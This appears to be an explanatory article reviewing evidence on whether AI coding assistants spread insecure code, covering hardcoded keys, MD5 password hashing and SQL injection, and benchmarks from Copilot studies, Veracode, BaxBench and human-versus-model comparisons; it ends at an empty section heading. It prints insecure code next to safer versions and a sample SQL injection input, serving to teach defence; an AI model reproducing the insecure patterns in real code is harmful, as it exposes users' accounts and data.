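# Do AI coding assistants spread insecure coding practices across the software ecosystem?

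## Insecure coding practices and how an assistant could spread them

An AI coding assistant uses a language model, a program trained to predict text, to write or change source code. The simplest assistants finish the line a programmer is typing. The most independent ones, known as coding agents, take an instruction in ordinary language, edit a project's files, run commands and submit the change with little help.

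Programmers made security mistakes long before AI coding assistants existed, and they copied many of them from tutorials, forums and each other's projects. Models learn from much of the same material, so an assistant might repeat those mistakes, or it might write the safe version more reliably than the average programmer does. Because millions of people use the same few models, an insecure pattern in one model's output could turn up in unrelated projects.

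Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. GitHub stores each project in a repository. Developers save their work as commits, which are recorded batches of changes. They can propose one or more commits to a project in a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it.

### Three insecure patterns

The examples below are in Python. The insecure version of each does what the programmer wanted, which is part of the problem.

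An API key is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another, in this case a payment service. A key written directly into the code is called a hardcoded secret.

```python
# insecure: the key is part of the code
client = PaymentClient(api_key="live_9f3c1a77e2")

# safer: the program reads the key from its settings when it runs
client = PaymentClient(api_key=os.environ["PAYMENT_API_KEY"])
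```

Anyone who can read a file that contains an account's secret key can use the account. Deleting the key from the file later does not help much, because it stays readable in the repository's history. The owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one.

The next pattern is weak cryptography, meaning a broken or unsuitable algorithm or setting. A careful website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a value computed from the password that nobody can directly reverse.

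```python
# insecure: MD5 is far too fast for this job
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

# safer: Argon2 is slow by design and adds random data to each password
stored = argon2.PasswordHasher().hash(password)
```

A thief who copies the database can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. With MD5, an algorithm from the early 1990s, one graphics card can try billions of guesses a second. Argon2 makes each guess take much more time and memory, and the random data gives two users with the same password different hashes.

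The last pattern is a database query that a program builds by joining strings.

```python
# insecure: whatever the visitor types becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# safer: the database receives the command and the name separately
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

In an SQL injection attack, a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` as a name, which makes the query's condition true for every row, so the program fetches the whole table of users.

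### From a pattern to a vulnerability

This literature often uses two numbering systems. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) describes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) as a standard taxonomy of flaw types, which the MITRE Corporation maintains. SQL injection is CWE-89 and hardcoded credentials are CWE-798 in any codebase. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public record of a specific vulnerability in a specific product. A flaw in a personal project has a CWE type but will probably never get a CVE, so CVE counts cover only a small, closely monitored part of the world's software.

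Researchers usually find flaws by static analysis, which searches code automatically without running it. A simple rule might flag every call to MD5. That rule catches the password example, but it also flags a photo program that uses MD5 to find duplicate pictures, which is a false positive because this use poses no security risk. Scanners also miss flaws, such as a key that the programmer split into two strings and joined later. Better tools trace data through the program to see, for instance, whether text from a web form can reach a database query.

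That tracing matters because the same line can be harmless or dangerous. If `name` in the query above can only come from a fixed list inside the program, the joined string is a security smell. This is a pattern that often signals a flaw, without proof that anyone could exploit it. If an outsider can choose `name` and can reach the running program, the joined string is an exploitable flaw. A smell can become an exploitable flaw years later, when a different developer connects the old function to a new web page.

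Schreiber and Tippe ran the scanner CodeQL over 7,703 public files in which a comment credited an AI tool, ChatGPT in about nine cases out of ten. The scanner reported 4,241 instances of 77 CWE types, but 87.9% of the files had none. The rules they used mix security checks with checks for maintainability and reliability, and a match does not show that an attack would succeed. More importantly, every file in the sample credited an AI tool, so the results do not show whether people would have done better. Testing that requires a baseline of human-written or copied code to compare with the generated code.

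### How a coding model is made, and where flaws could enter

Developers first pretrain a coding model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including public code. If that code often hashes passwords with MD5, which is insecure, the model can learn to do the same in files that handle passwords. The effect depends on context, since a model also trained on warnings against MD5 may have learned both the insecure and the secure practice and produce whichever fits the surrounding code.

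Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Schreiber and Tippe note that developers often add curated, high-quality code to improve security and correctness. The examples can make the model less likely to repeat insecure practices found in public code, or more likely to if nobody checked the examples for flaws.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the obvious score is whether the program passes its tests. This functional reward measures whether the code works, but not whether it is secure. For example, a test that logs a user in with the right password passes whether the program hashes passwords with MD5 or Argon2. Such a reward doesn't favour the secure version, and it might even favour the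 insecure one if the secure version takes more steps that could fail.

The remaining candidate cause is over-trust, which means accepting generated code with less checking than its reliability warrants. This cause does not depend on the model's training. Two developers can receive the same flawed line from the same model, and only the one who doesn't read it passes the flaw on to users. All three causes can operate at once, and most measurements do not separate their effects.

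AI-generated code may also degrade the data used to train later models once it becomes public. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) raise this possibility in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* as a reason to track AI-written code, but they did not test it.

### How much code AI tools write

The most current figure comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual count of activity on its platform. More than 40% of pull requests opened in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That is 110 million pull requests in one month.

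This is the best single estimate available, with some qualifications. It counts pull requests, not lines of code. It is also a minimum, because GitHub can only count the agents it detects (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories as well as public ones. GitHub also sells its own assistant, Copilot, so it has an interest in people believing that everyone uses one.

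The visible share is lower in public code alone. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a market-research report, found visible traces of a coding agent in 22% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages in July 2026. The share is lower still in the packages that other software depends on most. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories for such packages and found that 5.32% of their commits carried an explicit AI marker in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025.

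Explicit markers miss a lot of AI use, though, because many tools commit under the developer's own name and leave no trace. Khosravani and Mockus combined several detection methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching for the agent's own account, the signal most adoption studies rely on, found only 28,154 of them (3.3%). The alternative is to judge the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes a classifier trained on Python functions from 2018, before capable models existed, and on AI-written counterparts. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), the classifier estimated that AI was already generating 29–30% of the Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024. A classifier can catch undeclared use, but it can also mislabel tidy human-written code as AI-generated.

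The undercount affects comparisons between AI and human code as well as the headline share. Studies of real projects mostly compare code attributed to AI, by a marker or a detector, with all other code. If that other code includes a lot of unmarked AI code, any true difference between AI and human code will look smaller than it is.

### What "ecosystem scale" means

A model that writes insecure code in a laboratory test has not yet harmed anyone. Four quantities determine how many flaws sit in the software that people actually use: the volume of code written in a year (V), the flaws per unit of code (r), the share of those flaws that someone catches before release (c), and how long the survivors last, in years, before someone fixes them or retires the software (L). When these stay fairly steady, the number of flaws in circulation at any moment is roughly

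V × r × (1 − c) × L

An assistant can change every term. In a hypothetical example, a group of companies adopts an assistant that writes somewhat safer code than their developers did.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written per year | 1,200,000 | 3,600,000 | +200% |
| Commits per year | 40,000 | 90,000 | +125% |
| Developers | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 2 | 1.5 | −25% |
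| Flaws per 100 commits | 6 | 6 | none |
| Flaws per developer | 24 | 36 | +50% |
| Flaws in total | 2,400 | 5,400 | +125% |

The code now has fewer flaws per line, but commits grew from 30 lines to 40, so the number of flaws per commit did not change. Each developer now produces 50% more flaws, and the total has more than doubled. With three times as much code, the number of flaws per line would have to fall by two thirds to keep the total constant.

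Each of these answers is right for a different question. Someone choosing between two tools cares about the rate, ideally measured on the same task, because a tool that writes twice as many lines for the same feature will look better per line without being any safer. The total matters to people whose medical records the finished software stores.

Suppose also that reviewers and scanners catch half of the flaws before release, and that the rest last two years. The number of flaws in circulation then rises from 2,400 to 5,400. To keep it at 2,400, the companies would have to catch about 78% of flaws before release, or still catch half but fix the rest within eleven months.

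Tripled volume is a realistic assumption. Rojas reports that commits on GitHub rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in one year, and that merged pull requests rose from 402 million to 1.3 billion in two. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in AI research and development repositories, the amount of code submitted per regular contributor grew by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, nearly tripling. These figures do not show how much of the new code reaches users, which matters because a flaw in an abandoned experiment harms few people. As EconoTimes points out, GitHub's totals also do not measure whether the software is good or useful.

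Commits are an especially unreliable unit for comparing flaw rates. In a small sample from the same projects, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for people. If both had the same flaw rate per line, the agent would look almost twice as bad per commit. Tools also differ in how often they commit. Amplifying counts about 25 commits per pull request for Claude Code and about two for GitHub Copilot, though it calls its count of Claude Code's pull requests the least certain in the comparison.

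The share of flaws caught before release is harder to estimate. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), and found that a human other than the author had reviewed 45.5% of them. *Comprehension Audits* reports that human review tends to fall as the signs of automation increase. But the gap in human review between pull requests with and without AI use disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific users account for much of it. Reviewers can also miss flaws, and neither source counted how many they found. Automated scanners may catch some flaws in code that no human reviewed.

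The formula leaves out whether the projects share the same flaw. If an assistant has put the same default password into a hundred unrelated projects, an attacker can get into all of them with one script, whereas a hundred different flaws would each need a separate attack. The repetition can also help defenders, since a single scanner rule would find all hundred copies, provided that somebody has noticed the pattern and the projects' owners run the scanner.

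## Code-writing tests with fixed prompts, 2021 to 2026

The most direct way to find out whether a model writes insecure code is to give it a fixed set of programming tasks and check the answers. Several of the best-known figures come from such tests, including the claim that AI introduces a security flaw 45% of the time. The meaning of these figures depends heavily on who chose the tasks and how they judged the answers.

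### The first large test

In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. That summer, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of its security, reported in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021).

"Asleep at the Keyboard?" tested Copilot on 18 of the 25 CWE types that MITRE lists as most dangerous, leaving out seven that its method could not examine. Each type had three scenarios, which were short unfinished programs in Python or C with an obvious completion that would work but contain the flaw. In one, Copilot had to write the part of a website that registers a new user and hashes the password, where a careless programmer might use the insecure MD5 algorithm. The unfinished programs did not contain the flaw, so any flaw in the result came from Copilot.

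Copilot offered up to 25 suggestions per scenario. The researchers discarded duplicates and code that would not compile, then checked the rest with CodeQL, or by hand where CodeQL could not be used. They looked only for the flaw each scenario was designed to test, and counted a program as vulnerable only if that flaw was definitely present. They did not check whether the code did its job, so code that failed at its task still counted as safe if they did not find the flaw.

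Two smaller experiments followed. One used 17 versions of a single database task to see how the wording and the surrounding code affected the result. The other used Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

| Experiment | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 flaw types in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| One database task in 17 versions | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Chip designs in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |
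| Total | 89 | 1,689 | about 40% |

The well-known 40% figure is an average of very different results. Half of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs. In one C scenario, where the task was to list the contents of a folder the user names, all 21 suggestions were vulnerable. None of the 18 suggestions were vulnerable in a Python scenario about redirecting visitors to another web address.

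Two of the insecure patterns from the previous section were common. In the three scenarios about storing passwords, 40 of 61 programs were vulnerable, and Copilot frequently used MD5 or a single round of SHA-256, a newer hash that is also too fast for passwords. Hardcoded credentials appeared in about half of the programs in two scenarios. In a third scenario, where the unfinished program already read its database password from the settings, only one of 22 suggestions contained a hardcoded credential.

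The database experiment tested the effect of surrounding code more carefully. With the basic prompt, 6 of 25 programs were open to SQL injection. When Pearce and colleagues added another function with a safe query to the file, none of 18 were. When the added function had an unsafe query, 17 of 18 were. Because the researchers changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the existing code caused the difference, at least for that task and that version of Copilot. It also suggests one way insecure habits persist, since an assistant that imitates the code around it will tend to add insecure code to projects that already contain it.

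Other changes had smaller and stranger effects. Naming a well-known Python programmer as the file's author gave 4 vulnerable programs out of 25, while naming Pearce gave 11 out of 24. With samples this small, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

### The replication

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the 29 Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot. By their count, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.5% to 27.3%, although Pearce and colleagues had put the earlier figure at 38.4%. GitHub had meanwhile added a filter to Copilot that targeted hardcoded credentials, SQL injection and unsafe file paths. In the replication, none of the 47 programs in the hardcoded-credential scenarios were vulnerable.

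But Majdinasab and colleagues also judged the code differently in their replication. They used a newer version of CodeQL, which could not run the original study's custom searches for hardcoded credentials or for one scenario about unpacking archives. In the password scenarios, they did not consider the strength of the hashing algorithm, although weak hashing was the main flaw counted in the original study.

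These seven scenarios account for the whole improvement. In the other 22, the vulnerable share calculated from the two papers' figures was 34% in the original study and 35% in the replication. Copilot's filter may well have reduced hardcoded credentials, but the two studies cannot show by how much. Results improved for some flaw types and worsened for others. For instance, the newer Copilot did worse on unsafe loading of YAML, a common format for settings files.

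### Veracode's 80 tasks

The longest-running series of tests comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaw types. In each task, the model receives a single function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the piece should do. The prompt does not mention security. Veracode runs its own scanner on the completed function, and the security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the scanner does not find the flaw.

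The four flaw types are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a website puts text from one visitor into a page without neutralising it, so a script hidden in the text runs in other visitors' browsers. Log injection is a similar problem in the records a program keeps of its own activity. The following made-up task is an example.

```python
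def record_login(name):
    # write a line to the log saying that this user has logged in
```

If visitors can put a line break in `name`, they can forge a second log entry. They can't do this if `name` always comes from a fixed list of staff. The function alone doesn't give the model enough information to distinguish these cases.

The table shows the average results. The figures by flaw type for October 2026 come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post that examines Veracode's results.

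| Security pass rate | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Headline average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Veracode attributes the large gap between the flaw types to what the model can see. A safe database query or a strong algorithm is the right choice whatever the rest of the program looks like, but to decide whether to neutralise text, a programmer needs to know where it came from, and the tasks do not show that. Half of the test therefore measures whether a model neutralises text as a precaution. That habit is worth measuring, but an assistant working on a real project can usually find out where the text comes from by reading other files.

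The split also explains why so many models have nearly the same score. A model that passed every task on weak cryptography and SQL injection and failed all the others would score exactly 50%. In July 2026, six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). A model that fails half the time may therefore be reliable on one kind of problem and fail almost every time on another, rather than being equally likely to fail on any task.

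For the same reason, the headline figure depends on which flaw types Veracode chose. With only the first two types, it would have been about 85% in July 2026, and with only the last two, about 14%. Neither figure measures the share of all AI-written code that is insecure, because every test task contains an opportunity for a particular flaw and most ordinary code does not. Schreiber and Tippe's scanner, for instance, flagged nothing in most of the public files they checked.

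### Where the October gain came from

Veracode (2026) described the rise from 56% to 62% as the first meaningful gain since 2025. Cross-site scripting is the only flaw type that changed by more than a point, from 15% to 18%. But each type makes up a quarter of the tasks, so this three-point rise should add less than one point to the average, which leaves about five points of the gain unexplained.

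Some of them may come from the choice of models. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the two averages cover different groups. Vonk points out that adding newer and stronger models could raise the average by itself.

One discrepancy remains, which Vonk also noticed. The four flaw types in October average 50.4%, almost 12 points below the headline figure. The two figures should match if each type has the same number of tasks and both figures cover the same models. There was also a gap in July 2025, when the four types averaged 48% and the headline figure was 55%.

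One possible explanation is that the figures by flaw type include every model Veracode has ever tested, more than 150 by spring 2026. Older results would then outweigh the new ones. The 18 new models would have to pass roughly 45% of the cross-site scripting tasks to raise such a pooled figure from 15% to 18%. This is a guess, because Veracode has not published its weighting and the explanation does not account for the gap in the first report.

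The top scores suggest that the newest models have improved on the hard flaw types. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place in October with 73%. If the test still had 20 tasks for each flaw type, perfect results on weak cryptography and SQL injection would have given them only 50%, so each model must have passed at least 46% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection combined. Cross-site scripting is therefore the most likely source of much of the gain, but the published figures do not show how much it contributed.

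Veracode announced that the new record of 73% beat a previous high of 68%, which GPT-5.5 scored in July 2026. But Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in October 2025. Each task is worth 1.25 points, so the new record beats GPT-5 Mini's score by less than one task.

Comparing successive models from the same company is more informative than looking at the average or the record. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, and Opus 5.5 scored 73% three months later, a difference of about nine tasks.

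### Reasoning, size and language

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do somewhat better on Veracode's test. In July 2026 they averaged 56%, compared with 51% for other models. The gap was much larger among OpenAI's GPT-5 models in 2025. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% and GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason first, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review.

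Reasoning may have helped the GPT-5 models, but it does not seem to be enough on its own. In the same round of tests, o4 Mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, scored 59%, the same as GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering. Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, scored 55%. Veracode also considers whether OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models on security tasks. Its tests cannot distinguish between these explanations because the models differ in many other ways. A better test would run the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

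Other differences between models had little effect in July 2026. Models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, while large models averaged 53% and small ones 51%. In October, large models reached 55% while small ones stayed at 51%. Vonk reports this as the first time Veracode saw size make a difference.

The programming language makes a bigger difference. Models passed 30% of the Java tasks in July 2026, against 63% of the Python tasks. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode hypothesizes that the cause is the large amount of old Java code in public repositories, much of it written before modern security practices. This is plausible, but Veracode did not examine any model's training data.

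### How far to trust the series

Veracode has an obvious interest in these results, and its press release for the July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends several of the company's own products as the remedy. Veracode also overstates the findings there. It acknowledges that it tested raw models, without the extra tools that agents have and without human reviewers, but then concludes that developers who choose coding models are "actually shipping vulnerable code" at the same rate as everyone else. The test cannot show that, because it ends before anyone can reject or repair the code. In the previous section's formula, it provides some evidence about the number of flaws written (r) but none about the share that someone catches before release (c).

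There is still a good case for Veracode's method, which has used the same tasks and rules since 2025. In *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, a post on the company's community site, SamHouston (2026) argues that this consistency makes the trend reliable. The two Copilot studies lack this advantage, since changes in the judging could account for the whole improvement. Veracode also published a gain, when a company that wanted only alarming numbers could have made the tasks harder each year.

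Even with a fixed method, the trend in the average depends on which models Veracode includes each time. Nobody outside the company can easily check how often the scanner is wrong, although Veracode says it picked flaw types that its scanner detects accurately. Like the original Copilot study, the test does not check whether the code works. Veracode reviewed a small sample by hand and found that code that passed by not doing the task was extremely rare.

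The most important gap is that no human programmers have done the 80 tasks. Veracode notes that people also find it difficult to trace data through a program. If professionals who saw only one function at a time also neutralised text in 15% of cases, the results would not show that the models are worse than people at this.

### Tests that run the code and attack it

Some newer tests avoid the weaknesses of scanners by running the finished program. They first check that it works and then test its security.

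Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) built one of the best-known of these tests, *BaxBench*. In each of its 392 tasks, a model writes the server side of a small web application from a specification. The researchers wrote ordinary tests and real attacks, such as SQL injection, for each application. When they published the benchmark, OpenAI's o1 wrote working code most often, in 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

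*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark closer to everyday work, which gives coding agents 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure.

SusVibes includes only requests for which a human programmer originally wrote a vulnerable version that somebody later had to fix, so the original programmers would have scored zero on security. The results show that agents often write vulnerable code where people had done so before, but they cannot show whether agents do this more often than people. The next section covers studies that give people and models the same tasks and so are better suited to that question.

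Later models write working code much more often. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was about, so at least 57% of each model's working answers contained the flaw. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, funded the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

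GPT-5.5 scored 68% in Veracode's study in the same month, roughly twice its score in Kabanov's study or more. Kabanov's requirement that the code also work explains only part of the difference, since even the weakest model in that study failed to produce working code in just 17% of tasks. Most of the difference must come from the tasks and from how each study judged security. A pass rate is useful for comparing models within one test, but it is a weak predictor of how a model would do on another.

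### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Veracode deliberately leaves security out of its prompts, reasoning that programmers do not always realise when a request has security implications. But programmers could add a security reminder to every prompt.

Reminding assistants to write secure code has had disappointing results so far. In the original Copilot study, Pearce and colleagues added the words "in a secure manner" to the database task, and the number of vulnerable programs rose from 6 out of 25 to 10 out of 25. The difference is too small to show that the reminder did harm, but the reminder did not help much. Copilot's model in 2021 mostly continued text and had little training in following instructions, so this result may not apply to current assistants.

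*BaxBench* tested both a general security reminder and a more specific one that named the flaws to avoid. With reminders, the programs that worked tended to be more secure, but often fewer programs worked. On SusVibes, hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem either. Both results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may respond better.

Even a reminder that names the right flaw is hard to use, because the programmer has to know about the danger in advance. Showing the model a secure example may work better. When Pearce and colleagues added a safe query to the file, none of the model's 18 suggestions was vulnerable to SQL injection, and the programmer did not have to mention security. That was one task with one early model, but the approach takes little effort to try in any project that already has some well-written code.

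## Generated code against human and copied code on the same tasks

An assistant that often writes insecure code could still improve security if programmers would otherwise have written or copied something worse. The fixed-prompt tests cannot show whether this happens because no people did the tasks. Other studies have compared generated code with code that people wrote, or posted online, for the same purpose. Their results conflict, probably largely because they used different human code.

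### What developers copied before assistants

Before AI assistants, programmers looked up a lot of code on Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's questions. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger et al., 2017) measured how much insecure code reached Android apps this way. The researchers collected 3,834 distinct security-related snippets from the site, labelled 1,360 by hand, and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier labelled about 30% of the full set insecure. The researchers then searched 1.3 million free Google Play apps for copies of the snippets.

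"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?" found security-related snippets from the site in 15.4% of the 1.3 million Android apps it examined, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The second figure is mostly due to a single snippet that appeared in 180,388 apps, so it doesn't mean that nearly all the advice on Stack Overflow was bad. An app that opens an encrypted connection should check the server's certificate to make sure it has reached the right server. This snippet makes the app accept any certificate, so an attacker on the same network can pose as the user's bank. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the total.

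The results for encrypting data were more balanced, with insecure snippets in 21,239 apps and secure ones in 19,452. The most common insecure snippet, found in 18,000 apps, used ECB, a setting that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns in the data.

A match does not prove that a developer copied the code from Stack Overflow. Far more apps matched code in questions (198,347) than code in answers (40,786), and people who ask a question often post code they already have. Some of that code may have come from an older tutorial that the app's developer had also read. Whatever the source, a single flaw had spread to well over 100,000 apps without AI.

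*You Get Where You're Looking For* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) found that developers who used Stack Overflow did worse on security tasks than those who used the official Android documentation, according to the University of Maryland, one of the two universities behind the project. An assistant might therefore improve the code of someone who would otherwise have searched Stack Overflow, but make no difference or do harm for someone who would have read the documentation.

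### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared Java code from Stack Overflow answers with code ChatGPT generated for the same questions. The questions were security-related and had been asked between 2008 and 2017. They gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) the full text of each question and asked for code that would compile. CodeQL can only analyse Java code that compiles, which left 108 pairs of snippets.

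| | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one flaw | 87 | 83 |
| Flaws in total | 248 | 302 |
| Types of flaw | 19 | 22 |
| Weak cryptography | 95 | 122 |
| Hardcoded credentials | 36 | 20 |

ChatGPT's snippets had 18% fewer flaws in total. (The paper says 20%, apparently because it divides the difference by the average of the two counts. One sentence in its conclusion also says that ChatGPT had more flaws, which contradicts its own results.)

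The difference in the totals is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but that test treats every flaw as a separate event. Flaws tend to cluster, and one Stack Overflow snippet had 24. When Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). The counts also include problems that have little to do with security, such as code that can never run. The study is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT was safer than Stack Overflow, but it does not suggest that ChatGPT was worse overall.

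Hardcoded credentials were an exception, with 36 in ChatGPT's code and 20 in Stack Overflow's. The difference was significant (p = 0.03), although one such result among 25 flaw types could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT's code had fewer weak cryptography flaws, but that difference was not significant.

Only 25% of the distinct flaws appeared in both ChatGPT's version of a snippet and the site's, so ChatGPT did not simply repeat the site's answers. Hamer and colleagues suggest that a model may lose some flaws when it combines many sources, but they did not test this.

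### Copilot in places where people had made mistakes

Another approach is to test an assistant at a point where a programmer is known to have made a mistake. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took 153 recorded vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects. For each one, they cut the file off just before the vulnerable code and accepted Copilot's first suggestion to continue it.

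Copilot repeated the original flaw in 51 cases (33.3%) and wrote the programmers' later fix in 39 (25.5%). In the other 63 cases (41.2%), its code resembled neither version. Three graduate students judged the suggestions that did not exactly match either version, without knowing which version was vulnerable.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as people at introducing vulnerabilities. Their experiment cannot show this because, like SusVibes, it only includes places where people had written vulnerable code. A second group of programmers might also have avoided many of these flaws. A fair comparison would also include places where people had written safe code, and count how often Copilot added a flaw there. The researchers also did not check Copilot's suggestions for new flaws, so it failed in at least 33% of these 153 places.

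Copilot's suggestion matched one of the two versions word for word in 66 cases, which suggests that some of these projects might have been in its training data. The experiment would understate how often Copilot repeats people's mistakes in new code if it had been trained on the repaired files, and overstate it if it had been trained on the vulnerable ones.

### The same functions written by people and by models

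*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) is the largest comparison. It used 507,044 Python and Java functions from nearly 17,000 GitHub projects. Models wrote their own version of each function from its docstring, a programmer's short description of what the function does.

The models were ChatGPT (again gpt-3.5-turbo), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The last two also received the function's signature, which gives its name and inputs. Each model had one attempt, and the prompts did not ask for secure code. The researchers checked all four versions with Semgrep, which scans program text for suspicious patterns.

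In September 2026, the same three researchers added 280,518 C functions, bringing the total to 787,562 (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, 2026). For the C functions, they used a newer OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, in place of ChatGPT. The Python and Java security results are the same in both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

| | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
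|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Functions with a security finding** | | | | |
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| **Findings per 1,000 lines** | | | | |
| Python | 7 | 21 | 25 | 17 |
| Java | 4 | 15 | 45 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 25 | 11 |

The figures per 1,000 lines are approximate, calculated from the total number of findings and the average length of a function. They show a much larger gap than the share of functions with findings does, because the models' functions were about half as long as the human-written ones. If a model did the same job in half the lines, the share of functions is the fairer measure. But Improta and colleagues suspect that the models often left out error handling and input checks. The researchers had no practical way to test whether the functions worked, so neither measure is clearly right.

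Semgrep also rates the severity of its findings. In Java, Qwen's code had 1.6 times as many high-severity findings as human code, ChatGPT's had 7.3 times as many and DeepSeek's had 10.9 times as many. The raw totals make human Python code look worse than they should, because about half of its findings were of one type, missing checks for unusual conditions, which Semgrep nearly always gave its lowest severity rating. Without that type, ChatGPT's Python code had about three times as many findings as human code, instead of 1.6 times.

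C is the only language in which human code had more high-severity findings than any model's code. The human code had 13,565, compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. Half of the findings in human C code were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The models' code had 23% to 51% fewer of these.

Having fewer buffer overflows does not necessarily mean that the models' code handled memory more safely. Their C functions were 45% to 73% shorter than the human ones, and for each model the amount of code fell by a larger percentage than the number of buffer overflows. The models' code also had more findings for race conditions, where an attacker can change something, such as a file, after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

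### Hardcoded secrets and weak cryptography

The two papers report counts only for the most common flaw types in each language, so the figures for these two patterns are incomplete.

| Findings per 1,000 functions | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded credentials, Java | 3.5 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 4.1 |
| Hardcoded encryption keys, Java | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Weak cryptography, Python | 3.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
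| Weak cryptography, C | 1.4 | not reported | 3.3 | 0.9 |

In two studies, ChatGPT hardcoded credentials more often than people did. One study compared its code with Stack Overflow answers and the other with Python functions from GitHub projects, and their agreement makes the finding more credible than either study would alone. ChatGPT's code had somewhat less weak cryptography than the Stack Overflow answers but about 50% more than the GitHub functions.

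Models often differ more from each other than from people. DeepSeek had almost six times as many hardcoded credentials as Qwen, whose rate was close to the human one. The overall result therefore depends a lot on which models are included, as does Veracode's average.

### How the choice of human code affects the result

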